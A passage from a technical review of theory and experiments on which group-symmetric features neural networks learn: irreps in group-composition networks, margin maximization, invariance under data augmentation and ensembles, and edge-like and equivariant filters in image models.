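where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 on a 15-hour clock, the right answer, 8, scores 2, the wrong answers 6 and 10 score 1, and all others score 0. For other groups, perfect accuracy is so far an experimental finding.

### Which irrep wins?

The highest energy a neuron can reach with an irrep of dimension d is proportional to 1/√d if the irrep is its own conjugate and 1/√(2d) otherwise. When He, Wang and colleagues trained a wide network on S₄, more neurons learned the higher-dimensional irreps, even though these have a lower maximum energy.

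Their explanation is the random start. An irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of the |G| coordinates of a list, and random weights spread evenly over these coordinates. A larger irrep therefore tends to start ahead. They did not report a run on S₅, but we can calculate both quantities for it:

| Irrep of S₅ | Highest energy, relative to sign | Average share of a random list |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0.8% |
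| Standard | 0.50 | 13% |
| Sign-standard | 0.50 | 13% |
| Each 5-dimensional irrep | 0.45 | 21% |
| 6-dimensional | 0.41 | 30% |

If S₅ behaves like S₄, many neurons should learn its six-dimensional irrep. But Wu and colleagues' ordering by ρ-set size puts that irrep last, and Chughtai and colleagues never found it in their 50 ReLU networks.

In this setting, neurons must learn the standard and sign-standard irreps equally often. (This is an inference from the energy formula, not one of the published theorems.) Let s(g) be the sign of a permutation g. Multiplying each of a neuron's three lists by s turns the standard irrep into sign-standard. This doesn't change the energy, because s(x)s(y)s(xy) = 1, and it doesn't change the probability of the random start. ReLU networks learn the standard irrep more often, so the preference must come from something the theorem leaves out. It could be ReLU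 itself, the missing part of the table, a penalty on large weights, limited width, or the way neurons interact later in training.

### Nine hours and fifteen hours

An orbit rule can't rank the frequencies of a clock with a prime number of hours. The smallest odd number of hours for which it can is nine. On a nine-hour clock, the cosine of frequency 3 repeats every three hours, so its orbit has size three, while frequencies 1, 2 and 4 have orbits of size nine.

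The theorem for Abelian groups predicts that each of the four frequencies will be learned by a quarter of the neurons, because every frequency enters the energy through the same formula, whatever its orbit. The theorem covers this case because nine is odd, provided that the two inputs share one list (l = r) and the starting weights point in uniformly random directions. If a neuron's chance of learning a frequency were instead inversely proportional to the frequency's orbit size, like the chance of success at each draw in the random search described earlier, frequency 3 would get half of the neurons and the others a sixth each.

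It isn't clear whether anyone has run the nine-hour case. But He, Wang and colleagues trained 1,024 neurons on pairs of numbers added modulo 3 and modulo 5, which is the same group as a 15-hour clock. They don't discuss orbits, but the group has three different orbit sizes:

| Frequencies on a 15-hour clock | Orbit of each | Share of neurons for each, by the theorem | Share for each, by the orbit rule |
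|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 14% | 33% |
| 3 and 6 | 5 | 14% | 20% |
| 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 15 | 14% | 7% |

Under the orbit rule, about 341 neurons would learn frequency 5 and about 68 would learn frequency 1. In the experiment, nearly the same number of neurons learned each of the seven frequencies. This is good evidence against an orbit preference in squaring networks trained on the full table, but the experiment didn't test ReLU networks trained on partial data.

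### Changing the encoding changes the order

So far, each group element has had its own entry in the lists, a scheme called one-hot encoding. *Sequential Group Composition*, by Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, allows other encodings. It encodes each group element by using that element to rearrange a fixed list of |G| numbers. On a clock, the code for hour h is the code for hour 0 shifted by h places. The network receives these codes and is trained with squared-error loss to output the code of the elements' product.

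Because the starting weights are close to zero, each neuron at first contributes almost nothing and slowly turns towards whatever part of the target the network still gets wrong. The neurons that match that part best then grow suddenly, the loss drops, and the process repeats with the remaining error. The network therefore learns one irrep at a time, and the loss plateaus in between, as it does near the symmetric saddles of linear networks.

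For products of m elements, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues prove that the next irrep is the one with the highest value of

q^(m + 1) / (Cd)^((m − 1)/2).

Here q is the strength of the irrep in the code (the largest singular value of its coefficient matrix), d is the irrep's dimension, and C is 1 if the irrep is real and 2 otherwise. For two elements this is q³/√(Cd). The q is cubed because the two inputs and the output all use the code.

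A five-hour clock has two frequencies to learn. Let the code for hour 0 be 2cos(2πt/5) + cos(4πt/5), where t runs from 0 to 4. Frequency 1 is twice as strong as frequency 2, so its value in the formula is eight times as high, and the network learns it first. Swapping the two amplitudes reverses the order:

| Code for hour 0 | Amplitudes of frequencies 1 and 2 | Learned first | Loss removed by the first step |
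|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −0.19, −1.31, −1.31, −0.19 | 2 and 1 | Frequency 1 | 80% |
| 3, −1.31, −0.19, −0.19, −1.31 | 1 and 2 | Frequency 2 | 80% |

The two codes contain the same five numbers in a different order. The task is the same for both codes, and both frequencies have orbits of size five. On a nine-hour clock, we could likewise make the network learn frequency 3 first or last by choosing the code.

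Dimension also matters. The six symmetries of a triangle have a one-dimensional sign irrep and a two-dimensional irrep that rotates and reflects the triangle. If both are equally strong, the network learns the sign irrep first. For products of two elements, the order reverses if the two-dimensional irrep is more than 12% stronger, since 1.12³ ≈ √2. For products of five, the threshold rises to 26%.

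Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues trained networks on this group with equal strengths, and the delay between learning the two irreps grew with the number of elements multiplied. But they also increased the starting weights 10,000-fold between the shortest and longest products, so product length may not be the only cause.

They argue that this explains why Chughtai and colleagues had trouble detecting a preference for low-dimensional representations, since the effect is small for products of two elements. The effect can't explain the preference for the standard representation over the sign-standard one, because the two have the same dimension and, in a one-hot code, the same strength.

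This bias towards low dimensions appears to contradict the S₄ result, where more neurons learned high-dimensional irreps. For a one-hot code and two elements, the formula reduces to 1/√(Cd), which equals the highest energy in the other theory. The two results probably measure different things. Most neurons may learn large irreps because these start ahead, while the few that learn small irreps reach a higher energy and grow first. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

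The step-by-step theorem also assumes that newly grown neurons stay with their irrep while they fit it, and that there are enough of them. The first assumption held approximately in experiments with small starting weights. For two elements, 12d³ neurons are enough for an irrep of dimension d, regardless of orbit size. That is 12 neurons for the sign irrep of S₅ and 768 each for the standard and sign-standard irreps.

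Squaring itself seems less important on clocks, since ReLU networks learned the frequencies in a comparable order. But when adding two numbers, networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, learned several frequencies at roughly the same time. The paper attributes this to tanh having no squared term near zero, because that term produces the product of the two inputs.

### The features with the largest margin

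Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derive the features from where training ends rather than how it gets there. The margin is the smallest lead, across all questions, that the right answer has over the highest-scoring wrong answer, after the weights are rescaled to a fixed total size. Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that as a penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, the weights with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds those weights.

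Morwani and colleagues study addition on a clock with p hours, using squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons trained on the full table. They prove that in every network with the largest margin, each neuron has a single frequency and every nonzero frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other networks answer every question correctly without single-frequency neurons, but their margins are smaller.

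The total size of the weights here is the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. A neuron's output also scales as the cube of its weights, so replacing one neuron with several smaller copies that produce the same combined output leaves the total unchanged. With the more common sum of squares, the same replacement would increase the total.

The proof begins with the average lead over all questions. If all wrong answers count equally, a neuron's contribution to this average is proportional to the energy E. So the neurons that raise the average lead most for their size have one frequency and aligned phases. Training produces these same neurons in the theory of He, Wang and colleagues.

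The average lead equals the smallest lead only if all the wrong answers tie, which is why every frequency has to appear. If the unwanted squared terms cancel and the frequency weights add up to 1, the right answer scores 1. The scores of all p answers add up to zero, so the wrong ones average −1/(p − 1), and the smallest lead can be at most 1 + 1/(p − 1). Reaching this limit requires equal weights on all frequencies. On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency gives a smallest lead of 0.0015, while all 56 give 1.009.

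The same calculation shows that favoring the frequency with the smallest orbit would reduce the right answer's lead on a clock with nine hours. With equal weights, the lead is 1.125. If frequency 3 had half of the weight and the other three frequencies had a sixth each, answers three hours away from the right one would score 0.25, and the lead would fall to 0.75.

In an experiment with a squaring network, the margin approached the predicted maximum during training. The ReLU networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 used only 10 to 15 of the 56 frequencies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a squaring network with at least 448 neurons, trained on the full addition table. Their networks had 128 neurons. Morwani and colleagues also prove that maximising the margin leads to irreps in other groups, such as the permutation groups, whose irreps are all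 real.

### Where does the coset structure come from?

A neuron can have a rank-one matrix without being constant on any cosets. For the standard irrep of S₅, compare two choices for the vector c in r(y) = aᵀρ(y)c:

| Vector c | Order of stabiliser | Orbit size |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 24 | 5 |
| (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) | 1 | 120 |

With the first vector, r(y) is constant on cosets, as in the ReLU networks, while with the second it can have a different value for every permutation. Both are rank one and, after rescaling, allow the same maximum energy. Wu and colleagues therefore add the condition that a neuron's vector must have a non-trivial stabiliser for the neuron to count as based on a ρ-set.

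In the squaring networks of He, Wang and colleagues, neurons should almost never meet this condition for the standard irrep. We can rotate c to any direction and adjust r and u to match without changing the energy or the probability of the random start, so every direction of c is equally likely. A vector has a non-trivial stabiliser here only if at least two of its five numbers are equal, which has probability zero for a random direction. This is again an inference from the formula, and it applies only while the scores are small.

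If the inference is right, the coset structure in ReLU networks must have another source, plausibly the ReLU itself. With squaring, any set of perpendicular vectors a gives an exact matrix product, so the vectors need not form an orbit. That identity fails with ReLU, but a finite number of neurons can give every question the same lead by summing over all pairs of vectors from an orbit, with a constant a. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the constant a, since networks with the largest margin must have a uniform lead. A penalty on weights or a limited width might then favour small orbits because they need fewer neurons.

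ReLU can't be the full explanation, however, because ReLU networks don't use cosets on clocks with a prime number of hours. Partial data could also matter, and existing experiments don't separate these causes. A direct test would repeat the S₅ experiments with squaring in place of ReLU, keep the data and weight penalty the same, and check whether the learned vectors still have equal entries.

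## When does training on symmetric data produce invariant features?

In many tasks the data are symmetric. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a rotation. Training on such data does not always produce invariant features, whose orbits are minimal because they contain only one point. Data augmentation, or training on transformed copies of each example, pushes a network towards invariance, but nobody has proved that it generally guarantees invariance in a single nonlinear network. In practice, augmented networks are often nearly invariant on data like their training data, but they are much worse at applying a symmetry to classes they have rarely seen transformed.

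### Pooling over an orbit

A theory of the visual cortex called i-theory gives a simple method for computing invariant features. *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2013) proposed comparing each new image with stored templates and pooling the results, much as two types of cell in the visual cortex seem to do. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015) made the mathematics more precise.

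Suppose a finite group G rearranges the pixels of an image x. Store a template t together with all its transformed copies gt, and compute

μ(x) = average over g of η(x · gt),

where x · gt is the dot product and η is any fixed function. To see that μ is invariant, transform the image by some h. Rearranging the pixels of both images in the same way doesn't change their dot product, so hx · gt = x · (h⁻¹g)t. As g runs through the group, so does h⁻¹g. The average therefore contains the same terms in a different order, and μ(hx) = μ(x). The network never has to transform the new image, because it only needs the stored copies of the template.

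To be useful, the pooled values must also tell different orbits apart. Take the 2×2 images again, with a template whose top row is lit:

| Image | Dot products with the four copies | Average | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lit on a diagonal | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two lit side by side | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The average of the squares can separate these images, although the plain average cannot. Anselmi and colleagues prove that if a representation records the whole distribution of dot products for every possible template, two images have the same representation only if they lie in the same orbit. Their proof covers compact groups in which the order of composition doesn't matter, such as rotations of the plane. They treat an orbit as a cloud of points, which is determined by its projections onto all lines. Neurons that test whether a dot product is below a threshold can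 measure each projection. With a limited number of templates, the separation is only approximate, but the number needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of images.

A template with a small orbit needs fewer stored copies but gives less information about the image. A diagonal template has only two copies, and they measure only the sums of opposite pixels. One pixel of brightness 2 therefore gives the same measurements as two opposite pixels of brightness 1. So i-theory gives a reason to avoid very symmetric templates, even though the pooled feature itself has a one-point orbit.

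For an object that fills a 10×10 window somewhere in a 100×100 image, the estimate by Anselmi and colleagues implies that a linear learner needs 100 times fewer examples if its input features are already invariant to position. But the construction shows only that a network could compute invariant features, not that training would find them.

### Averaging a predictor over the group

There is a simple argument that training should favour symmetry. Suppose the data contain every transformed copy of each example equally often. Take any predictor f and define its group average

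f̄(x) = average over g of g⁻¹f(gx).

To average a predictor f over a group, we transform the input by each group element g, apply f, undo the transformation on the output with g⁻¹, and average the results. The average f̄ is always equivariant. If the right answer doesn't change under the group, g⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, so f̄ is invariant.

Many common losses, including squared error, are convex functions of the prediction, so the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). If transforming both the prediction and the right answer leaves the loss unchanged, f̄ therefore never has a higher loss than f. For squared error, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, write the difference exactly:

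loss of f = loss of f̄ + variance of f's predictions over the orbit.

For example, suppose the right answer is 1 for all four rotations of an image and a network predicts 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6. Its average squared error is 0.14. The average prediction is 1.1, which has a squared error of 0.01, and the variance of the predictions accounts for the other 0.13.

The argument compares predictors, though, and a network may be unable to compute its own group average. One example is a network with a single weight w that computes ReLU(wx). Its training inputs are 1 and −1, and the correct output is 1 for both, so the task is invariant under changing the sign of x.

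| Predictor | Output at 1 | Output at −1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| w = −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| w = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Group average of w = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The group average has the lowest loss, but no value of w produces it. The only invariant network of this form is w = 0, which has the highest loss in the table. Gradient descent from a positive weight ends at w = 1, and from a negative weight at w = −1. **Full augmentation can therefore produce a network that is not invariant even on its own training data.**

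With more neurons, this network could compute the average, but its loss would still not be convex in the weights, so we couldn't use Jensen's inequality to determine where gradient descent ends up. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves a weaker result for networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. With augmented data, training that starts at an equivariant setting stays equivariant, and if the loss has a unique minimum, that minimum is equivariant. The second conclusion doesn't apply to the one-weight network because its loss has two minima, which the symmetry exchanges.

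In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) prove that, for these networks trained with squared error, data augmentation and built-in invariance give the same critical points, all of which are saddles except the global optimum. Penalising non-invariance instead adds more saddles, but the solution approaches the invariant one as the penalty grows. For more general networks, *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that augmentation combined with regularisation can make the trained model equivariant.

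### How close do augmented networks come?

Shen and colleagues used their formula to measure how much of the loss comes from imperfect equivariance in molecular models with no built-in rotation symmetry. One model, EScAIP, predicts the force on each atom, so its output should rotate with the molecule. The share of its held-out loss due to imperfect equivariance fell to 0.1% within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, and the number of steps hardly depended on the size of the training set.

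They attribute this to equivariance being the easier part of the task. The curvature of that part of the loss varies much less between directions (its condition number was 1,000 times lower), so gradient descent can reduce it quickly. The share of the loss due to imperfect equivariance later rose to 0.3% in the default run, because the equivariance error levelled off while the other errors kept shrinking. With only 500 or 5,000 training examples, the equivariance error grew as training continued. In Proteína, a model that generates protein backbones, imperfect equivariance still accounted for up to about 6% of the loss after a million steps, depending on how much noise the input contained.

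These figures describe outputs on molecules like those in the training data but don't show which features the networks use. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, looked inside small Transformers that classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. They first compared how many augmented copies the networks needed to learn different symmetries. The table adds the dimension of each group.

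| Transformations of space | Dimension of group | How easily Transformers learned invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 | Most easily |
| Shifts | 3 | Most easily |
| Rotations, with or without reflections | 3 | Easily, but with more copies |
| Rotations and shifts | 6 | Less easily |
| Rotations, shifts and scaling | 7 | Less easily |
| Linear maps that preserve volume and orientation | 8 | Least easily |
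| All invertible linear maps | 9 | Least easily |
| Invertible linear maps and shifts | 12 | Least easily |

Santos-Escriche and colleagues emphasise that the groups in the first five rows preserve angles. But the ranking also follows the groups' dimension, and the orbit of an irregular shape has the same dimension as the group. A fixed number of copies covers a larger orbit more thinly, so orbit size could explain part of the ranking. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because on a second data set the networks learned the seven-dimensional group efficiently but the eight-dimensional one poorly, and one extra dimension seems too little to account for that difference.

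The design of a Transformer offers a better explanation, at least for rotations. Its attention layers compare each pair of points xᵢ and xⱼ with a score proportional to

xᵢᵀBxⱼ,

where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, this is proportional to the dot product of the two points, which rotations and reflections leave unchanged. After training with 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention patterns barely changed when the researchers rotated new shapes. A single network can therefore learn features that are very nearly invariant when its architecture makes them easy to compute.

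The Transformers also stayed fairly accurate under transformations larger than any in training. In this test, shifts were hardest for all three architectures. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately before pooling, did little better than guessing on large shifts.

### Ensembles that are invariant on average

The average of many networks trained on augmented data can be invariant even when each network is not. In the one-weight example, if positive and negative starting weights are equally likely, half of the networks end at w = 1 and half at w = −1. Their average output is |x|/2, which is exactly invariant for every x, including values not seen in training.

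Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that this happens in general for infinitely wide networks. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, extended the result to networks of any width. Their proof has three steps:

1. Transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights and then the output: f_w(gx) = g · f_v(x), where v = g⁻¹w.
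2. Augmentation gives w and gw the same loss, so the gradient is equivariant, just as it is for permutations of hidden neurons.
3. If w and gw are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely throughout training. Averaging over all the networks therefore gives an equivariant function.

The usual Gaussian initial weights meet the condition in the third step if the architecture allows the transformed weights. A convolutional filter with an asymmetric shape does not allow them, because rotating it can move weights outside the filter.

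In one experiment, Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnets. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn doesn't change its energy. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while the average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by 0.8%.

They also trained image networks on Fashion-MNIST with 16 rotations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave 12.77 of the 16 rotated copies of a digit the same label as the original, while an ensemble of 100 networks did so for 15.24. A network with built-in rotation symmetry scored 15.08, short of 16 because rotating a pixel image by an angle other than a quarter turn slightly changes its content.

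An ensemble pools over an orbit of trained networks, much as Anselmi's construction pools over an orbit of templates, so no member needs to contain an invariant feature. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) calls a guarantee of this kind "not very informative for a single model", because one network starts from one point instead of a symmetric cloud of points. Ensembles are a practical way to get invariant predictions, but they don't explain why any particular network would learn invariant features.

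### When invariance requires Fourier weights

If a network becomes invariant, we can sometimes work out its weights. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that in certain networks with complex weights, invariance to a finite group forces each neuron's weights to be an irreducible representation of that group, up to a linear transformation.

The proof is short for one neuron on a clock with n hours. Let the neuron compute |w · x|², where w and x are lists of n complex numbers and w · x is the sum of w(t)x(t) over all hours t. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If the output never changes, the shifted weights must equal the original ones times a complex number c of absolute value 1, since no other change preserves |w · x|² for every x. So w(t + 1) = c · w(t). Going once round the clock multiplies the weights by cⁿ,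 and since this returns to the starting hour, cⁿ = 1. The only solutions are

w(t) = w(0) · e^(2πikt/n),

which are the Fourier frequencies.

Real weights allow only c = 1 or c = −1, so a single real neuron of this kind must have equal or alternating weights. A real network can use any other frequency by adding the squares of two neurons, one with cosine weights and one with sine weights. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that complex weights are unusual in machine learning.

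Their theorem for deeper networks also excludes Anselmi's construction, because it requires the later layers to give each first-layer neuron a different weight when inputs are small. In that construction, a layer contains every shifted copy of a template and adds their outputs with equal weights, which makes it invariant for any template, even one that is not a wave. So a network can achieve invariance with Fourier weights or with sets of transformed copies of a template.

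If a network's weights are also orthogonal and there are enough of them, they contain every irrep, and one can recover the group's multiplication table from them. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks to give the same output for an input and its transformed copy, with a penalty that kept the weights nearly orthogonal. They recovered the correct tables from the weights for three groups with six or eight elements, and usually still could when the data was moderately noisy.

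The theorem assumes invariance and doesn't explain how training would produce it. It also doesn't favor any frequency, because |w · x|² is invariant for all of them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* does derive single-irrep neurons from the training process, but for the task of multiplying group elements.

### What an equivariant map cannot do

Exact equivariance has a cost. If a transformation g leaves the input x unchanged, then an equivariant map f must satisfy

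g · f(x) = f(g · x) = f(x),

so g leaves the output unchanged too. An output is always at least as symmetric as its input, and its orbit is never larger.

A rotation-equivariant network cannot erase just one of the two lit pixels in a diagonal 2×2 image. The input is the same after a half turn, so the output must be too, and the network can only erase both pixels or neither. Adding a random number to the input would break the tie between the two pixels.

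Winter, Bertolini and colleagues encountered this limit in *Unsupervised Learning of Group Invariant and Equivariant Representations* (2022), using an autoencoder that represents a shape separately from its orientation. For a square, the network can determine the rotation only up to multiples of a quarter turn. This does no harm here because all four possible rotations reconstruct the same image.

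An ordinary network trained on augmented data can break the rule, but squared error discourages this. If half of the training answers erase one pixel and half erase the other, the prediction with the lowest loss leaves both at half brightness.

### Do networks extend a symmetry to new classes?

A person who has seen many objects from all sides can usually recognise a new one upside down. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether image networks can do something similar. They used images of handwritten Japanese characters, each randomly rotated. The largest class had 4,828 of the 7,864 training images and the smallest had 5.

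The networks' predictions changed little when the researchers rotated characters from large classes, but changed much more when they rotated characters from small ones. Showing the small classes more often reduced this difference but didn't remove it. The same pattern appeared when all classes had the same number of original characters and differed only in the number of transformed copies. Invariance therefore depended mainly on how much variation the networks had seen within each class.

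In a stricter test, Perin and Deny (2024, *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*) trained three kinds of network on digits in eight orientations but left out the upright version of one digit. All three recognised the missing pose much less accurately than the other poses. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more orientations did.

Their explanation uses the fact that very wide networks behave like kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. In the simplest version, two classes have N poses each, and the 2N images alternate between the classes around a circle. Let λ₀, λ₁, … be the strengths of the Fourier frequencies in the table of similarities, and let λ_N be the strength of the frequency that alternates from one image to the next. If we leave out an image whose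 right answer is 1, the prediction is 1 − ε, where

ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

With two poses per class, each image has two neighbours from the other class and one partner from its own. Here are two cases, where the similarity of an image to itself is 1:

| Similarity to each neighbour | Similarity to partner | ε | Prediction (right answer is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
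| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The network misclassifies the missing pose when that pose looks more like the other class than like other poses of its own class. Seeing the other class in every pose doesn't help, because only the similarities matter. Perin and Deny conclude that ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already in their architecture. They succeed when the classes are far apart or the poses are close enough together.

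Here the size of an orbit does affect what a network learns. Perin and Deny point out that the rotated copies of a nearly round "o" are almost identical, while those of a single bright dot don't overlap at all. All else being equal, a network should fill in a missing pose more easily for the "o", because its orbit is more compact. This is an effect of distances within an input's orbit, not a preference for features with small orbits.

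The theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks whose similarities between inputs stay fixed during training. Its predictions matched trained networks of normal size well in most tests, but were too crude for convolutional networks that average over the whole image in their last layer. The Transformers above extrapolated well, which doesn't contradict the theory, because every class had transformed copies in their training data and attention can easily compute the dot products that rotations preserve.

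### Invariance from discarding information

A rival explanation, which doesn't use groups, is that a network becomes invariant because it discards whatever the task doesn't need. In 2018, Achille and Soatto studied how noise and regularisation affect learned invariances, and the core of the argument is an inequality about information.

Suppose there are eight equally likely 2×2 images: the four rotations of a single lit pixel and the four rotations of two pixels lit side by side. An image carries three bits of information, one for its class and two for its rotation. A layer that keeps two bits about the image, including the class, has room for at most one bit about the rotation. A layer that keeps only the class must be fully invariant. In general, if a nuisance such as rotation is independent of the class and a layer keeps everything relevant to the class, then

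information about the nuisance ≤ information about the input − information about the class.

This covers changes that have no inverse, such as blurring an image or hiding part of it. A result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that this generality matters. They tested changes in background brightness and stroke thickness, which can destroy detail and so don't form a group, and found that invariance depended on class size in the same way as it did for rotations.

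*SEIS* (2026) reports that in trained image classifiers, invariance rises and equivariance falls towards the deeper layers. One would expect this if each layer discards more of what the task doesn't need, but the pooling built into these networks could also produce it. In a network that labels every pixel, augmentation mainly strengthened equivariance in the later layers that rebuild the image, where position matters.

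A layer that copies the whole image also allows a perfect answer, so the inequality doesn't explain why a network would discard anything. Something else has to limit the information, such as noise, a penalty on weights or a narrow layer. The inequality also doesn't determine which features a network learns, because recoding a layer reversibly leaves its information unchanged. Fourier weights are no better by this measure than any other complete set of invariants.

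Information-based measures of equivariance have the same problem. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) checks how well a layer's response to an input determines its response to the transformed input, and vice versa. This doesn't require knowing how the group acts inside the network. But any layer that loses no information passes the test for any reversible transformation, even with random weights, because one can recover the input, transform it and compute the new response.

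The molecular models are the hardest case for the information account, which says that networks learn symmetry by discarding information. A force points in a direction, so a network that predicts forces cannot discard the molecule's orientation. EScAIP nevertheless became almost perfectly equivariant within a few thousand steps. Group averaging explains why equivariance lowers the loss in this case, but the information account does not.

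## Do image and language models show the predicted features?

Image networks learn edge detectors in their first layer, as the 2014 account predicts, but the content of photographs explains this better than small orbits do. Networks can learn local filters from one set of images and spread-out waves from another, even when both sets have the same symmetry. Image networks also keep many rotated copies of one feature, so they store whole orbits instead of selecting for features with small orbits. Symmetries in how often words appear together predict how language models arrange months and musical chords. But the strongest pattern in the text dominates the arrangement, and for the months that pattern has the largest possible orbit.

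### Edges and the content of photographs

The weights of a first-layer neuron form an image called its filter. Networks that classify photographs learn many Gabor filters, which are short patches of stripes at one position and angle. Paul and Venkatasubramanian attribute these filters to the large stabiliser of an edge under linear maps of the plane. Their calculation does not use the training data, so it would rank shapes the same way for a network trained on anything else.

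Two older explanations attribute edge-like features to the structure of natural images. Sparse coding looks for features that can represent each image using only a few at a time. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for features whose strengths vary independently from image to image. In the 1990s, researchers showed that both methods produce local, edge-like filters from natural images. This makes sense because most objects have fairly uniform surfaces and abrupt boundaries, so an edge detector responds in only a few places.

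Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained without a preference for sparse features, and restricted Boltzmann machines, tended to learn filters that cover the whole image. This is a difficulty for Paul and Venkatasubramanian's principle, which is meant to cover both kinds of network, because an edge has the same orbit whether or not training rewards sparsity. Other autoencoders and Boltzmann machines have learned local filters, so the outcome seems to depend on the data and the training method.

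### Same symmetry, different filters

Photographs have an approximate translation symmetry, because an object can appear almost anywhere in the frame. Two very different sets of filters respect this symmetry. One consists of shifted copies of a small local template. The other consists of Fourier waves that cover the whole image, and shifting one of these waves gives a combination of waves of the same frequency.

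Even the correlations between pixels may not settle which set suits the data. Put four pixels in a ring. In one data set, each image has a random pixel equal to +1 or −1, and the rest are zero. In the other, each image is plus or minus one of four waves, chosen at random:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0), (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71).

Shifting every image around the ring leaves both data sets unchanged. In both, each pixel has a variance of ¼ and no two pixels are correlated. But sparse coding would choose single-pixel detectors for the first data set and waves for the second, because each image then needs only one feature. A single lit pixel takes three waves to build, and the uniform image takes four single pixels.

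In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found the same dependence on the data in trained networks. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to distinguish two classes of artificial 28×28 images. Correlations between pixels extended twice as far in one class as in the other. To make each image, they drew smooth random brightness values from a Gaussian distribution and passed each pixel through a function that pushed it towards one of two extremes, which created sharp edges. As a control, they used Gaussian images with the same symmetry and correlations but no sharp edges.

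With the sharp-edged images, about half the neurons learned local filters, whose centres spread out to cover the image. The rest learned combinations of high-frequency waves. With the Gaussian images, every neuron learned combinations of waves and none became local.

Orbit size can't explain this difference, because both experiments use the same group, so each filter has the same orbit in both. If anything, a preference for small orbits would favour waves, because on a ring of 40 pixels, a wave that repeats every five pixels has only five distinct shifted copies, while a local bump has 40.

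Lufkin and colleagues worked out when a single ReLU neuron becomes local in a task of this kind. This depends mainly on the excess kurtosis of each pixel's brightness, which measures how common extreme values are. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2, the lowest possible value, for a pixel that is always +1 or −1. When it is sufficiently negative, the larger weights in a neighbourhood grow disproportionately fast and the filter shrinks to a bump. The filter stays spread out if the excess kurtosis is sufficiently positive, because large weights then lose this advantage. Simulations from 30 random starts gave very consistent results.

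Non-Gaussian data are therefore not enough to produce local filters. Lufkin and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition on the correlations, the neuron learns a pure wave from any data whose probability density has elliptical contours, no matter how far the data are from Gaussian.

This theory and ICA make different predictions for data with positive excess kurtosis. In simulations on such data, ICA still found local filters, whereas networks with ten hidden neurons learned waves. The theory also doesn't fully explain edge detectors, because its filters are local but aren't tuned to any particular angle. Sparse coding and ICA still explain the full Gabor shape better.

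### Whole orbits of features

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that many neurons in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs, are transformed copies of one another. For example, the network has ten curve detectors that differ mainly in angle. When the researchers rotated images that activate one of these detectors, the others responded in turn. Other sets of neurons detect the same feature in different colours or sizes. Mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, are more common in the middle layers.

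Stabilisers determine how many different copies a family can have. A half turn leaves a line unchanged, so line detectors repeat after 180°. Detectors for cross-hatched textures repeat after 90°. With 16 evenly spaced rotations, there would be 16 different curve detectors, 8 line detectors and 4 hatch detectors. Neurons that detect one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other have a more unusual stabiliser. Rotating such a detector by half a turn swaps its two sides, and swapping the hues undoes this, so the combination leaves it unchanged.

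According to the 2014 account, each learned feature should have a small orbit. InceptionV1 instead has many features with large orbits, and it contains copies from all around each orbit. A rotation roughly permutes its ten curve detectors, so the family is nearly unchanged even though each detector changes. One reason for having so many copies is that photographs contain curves at every angle.

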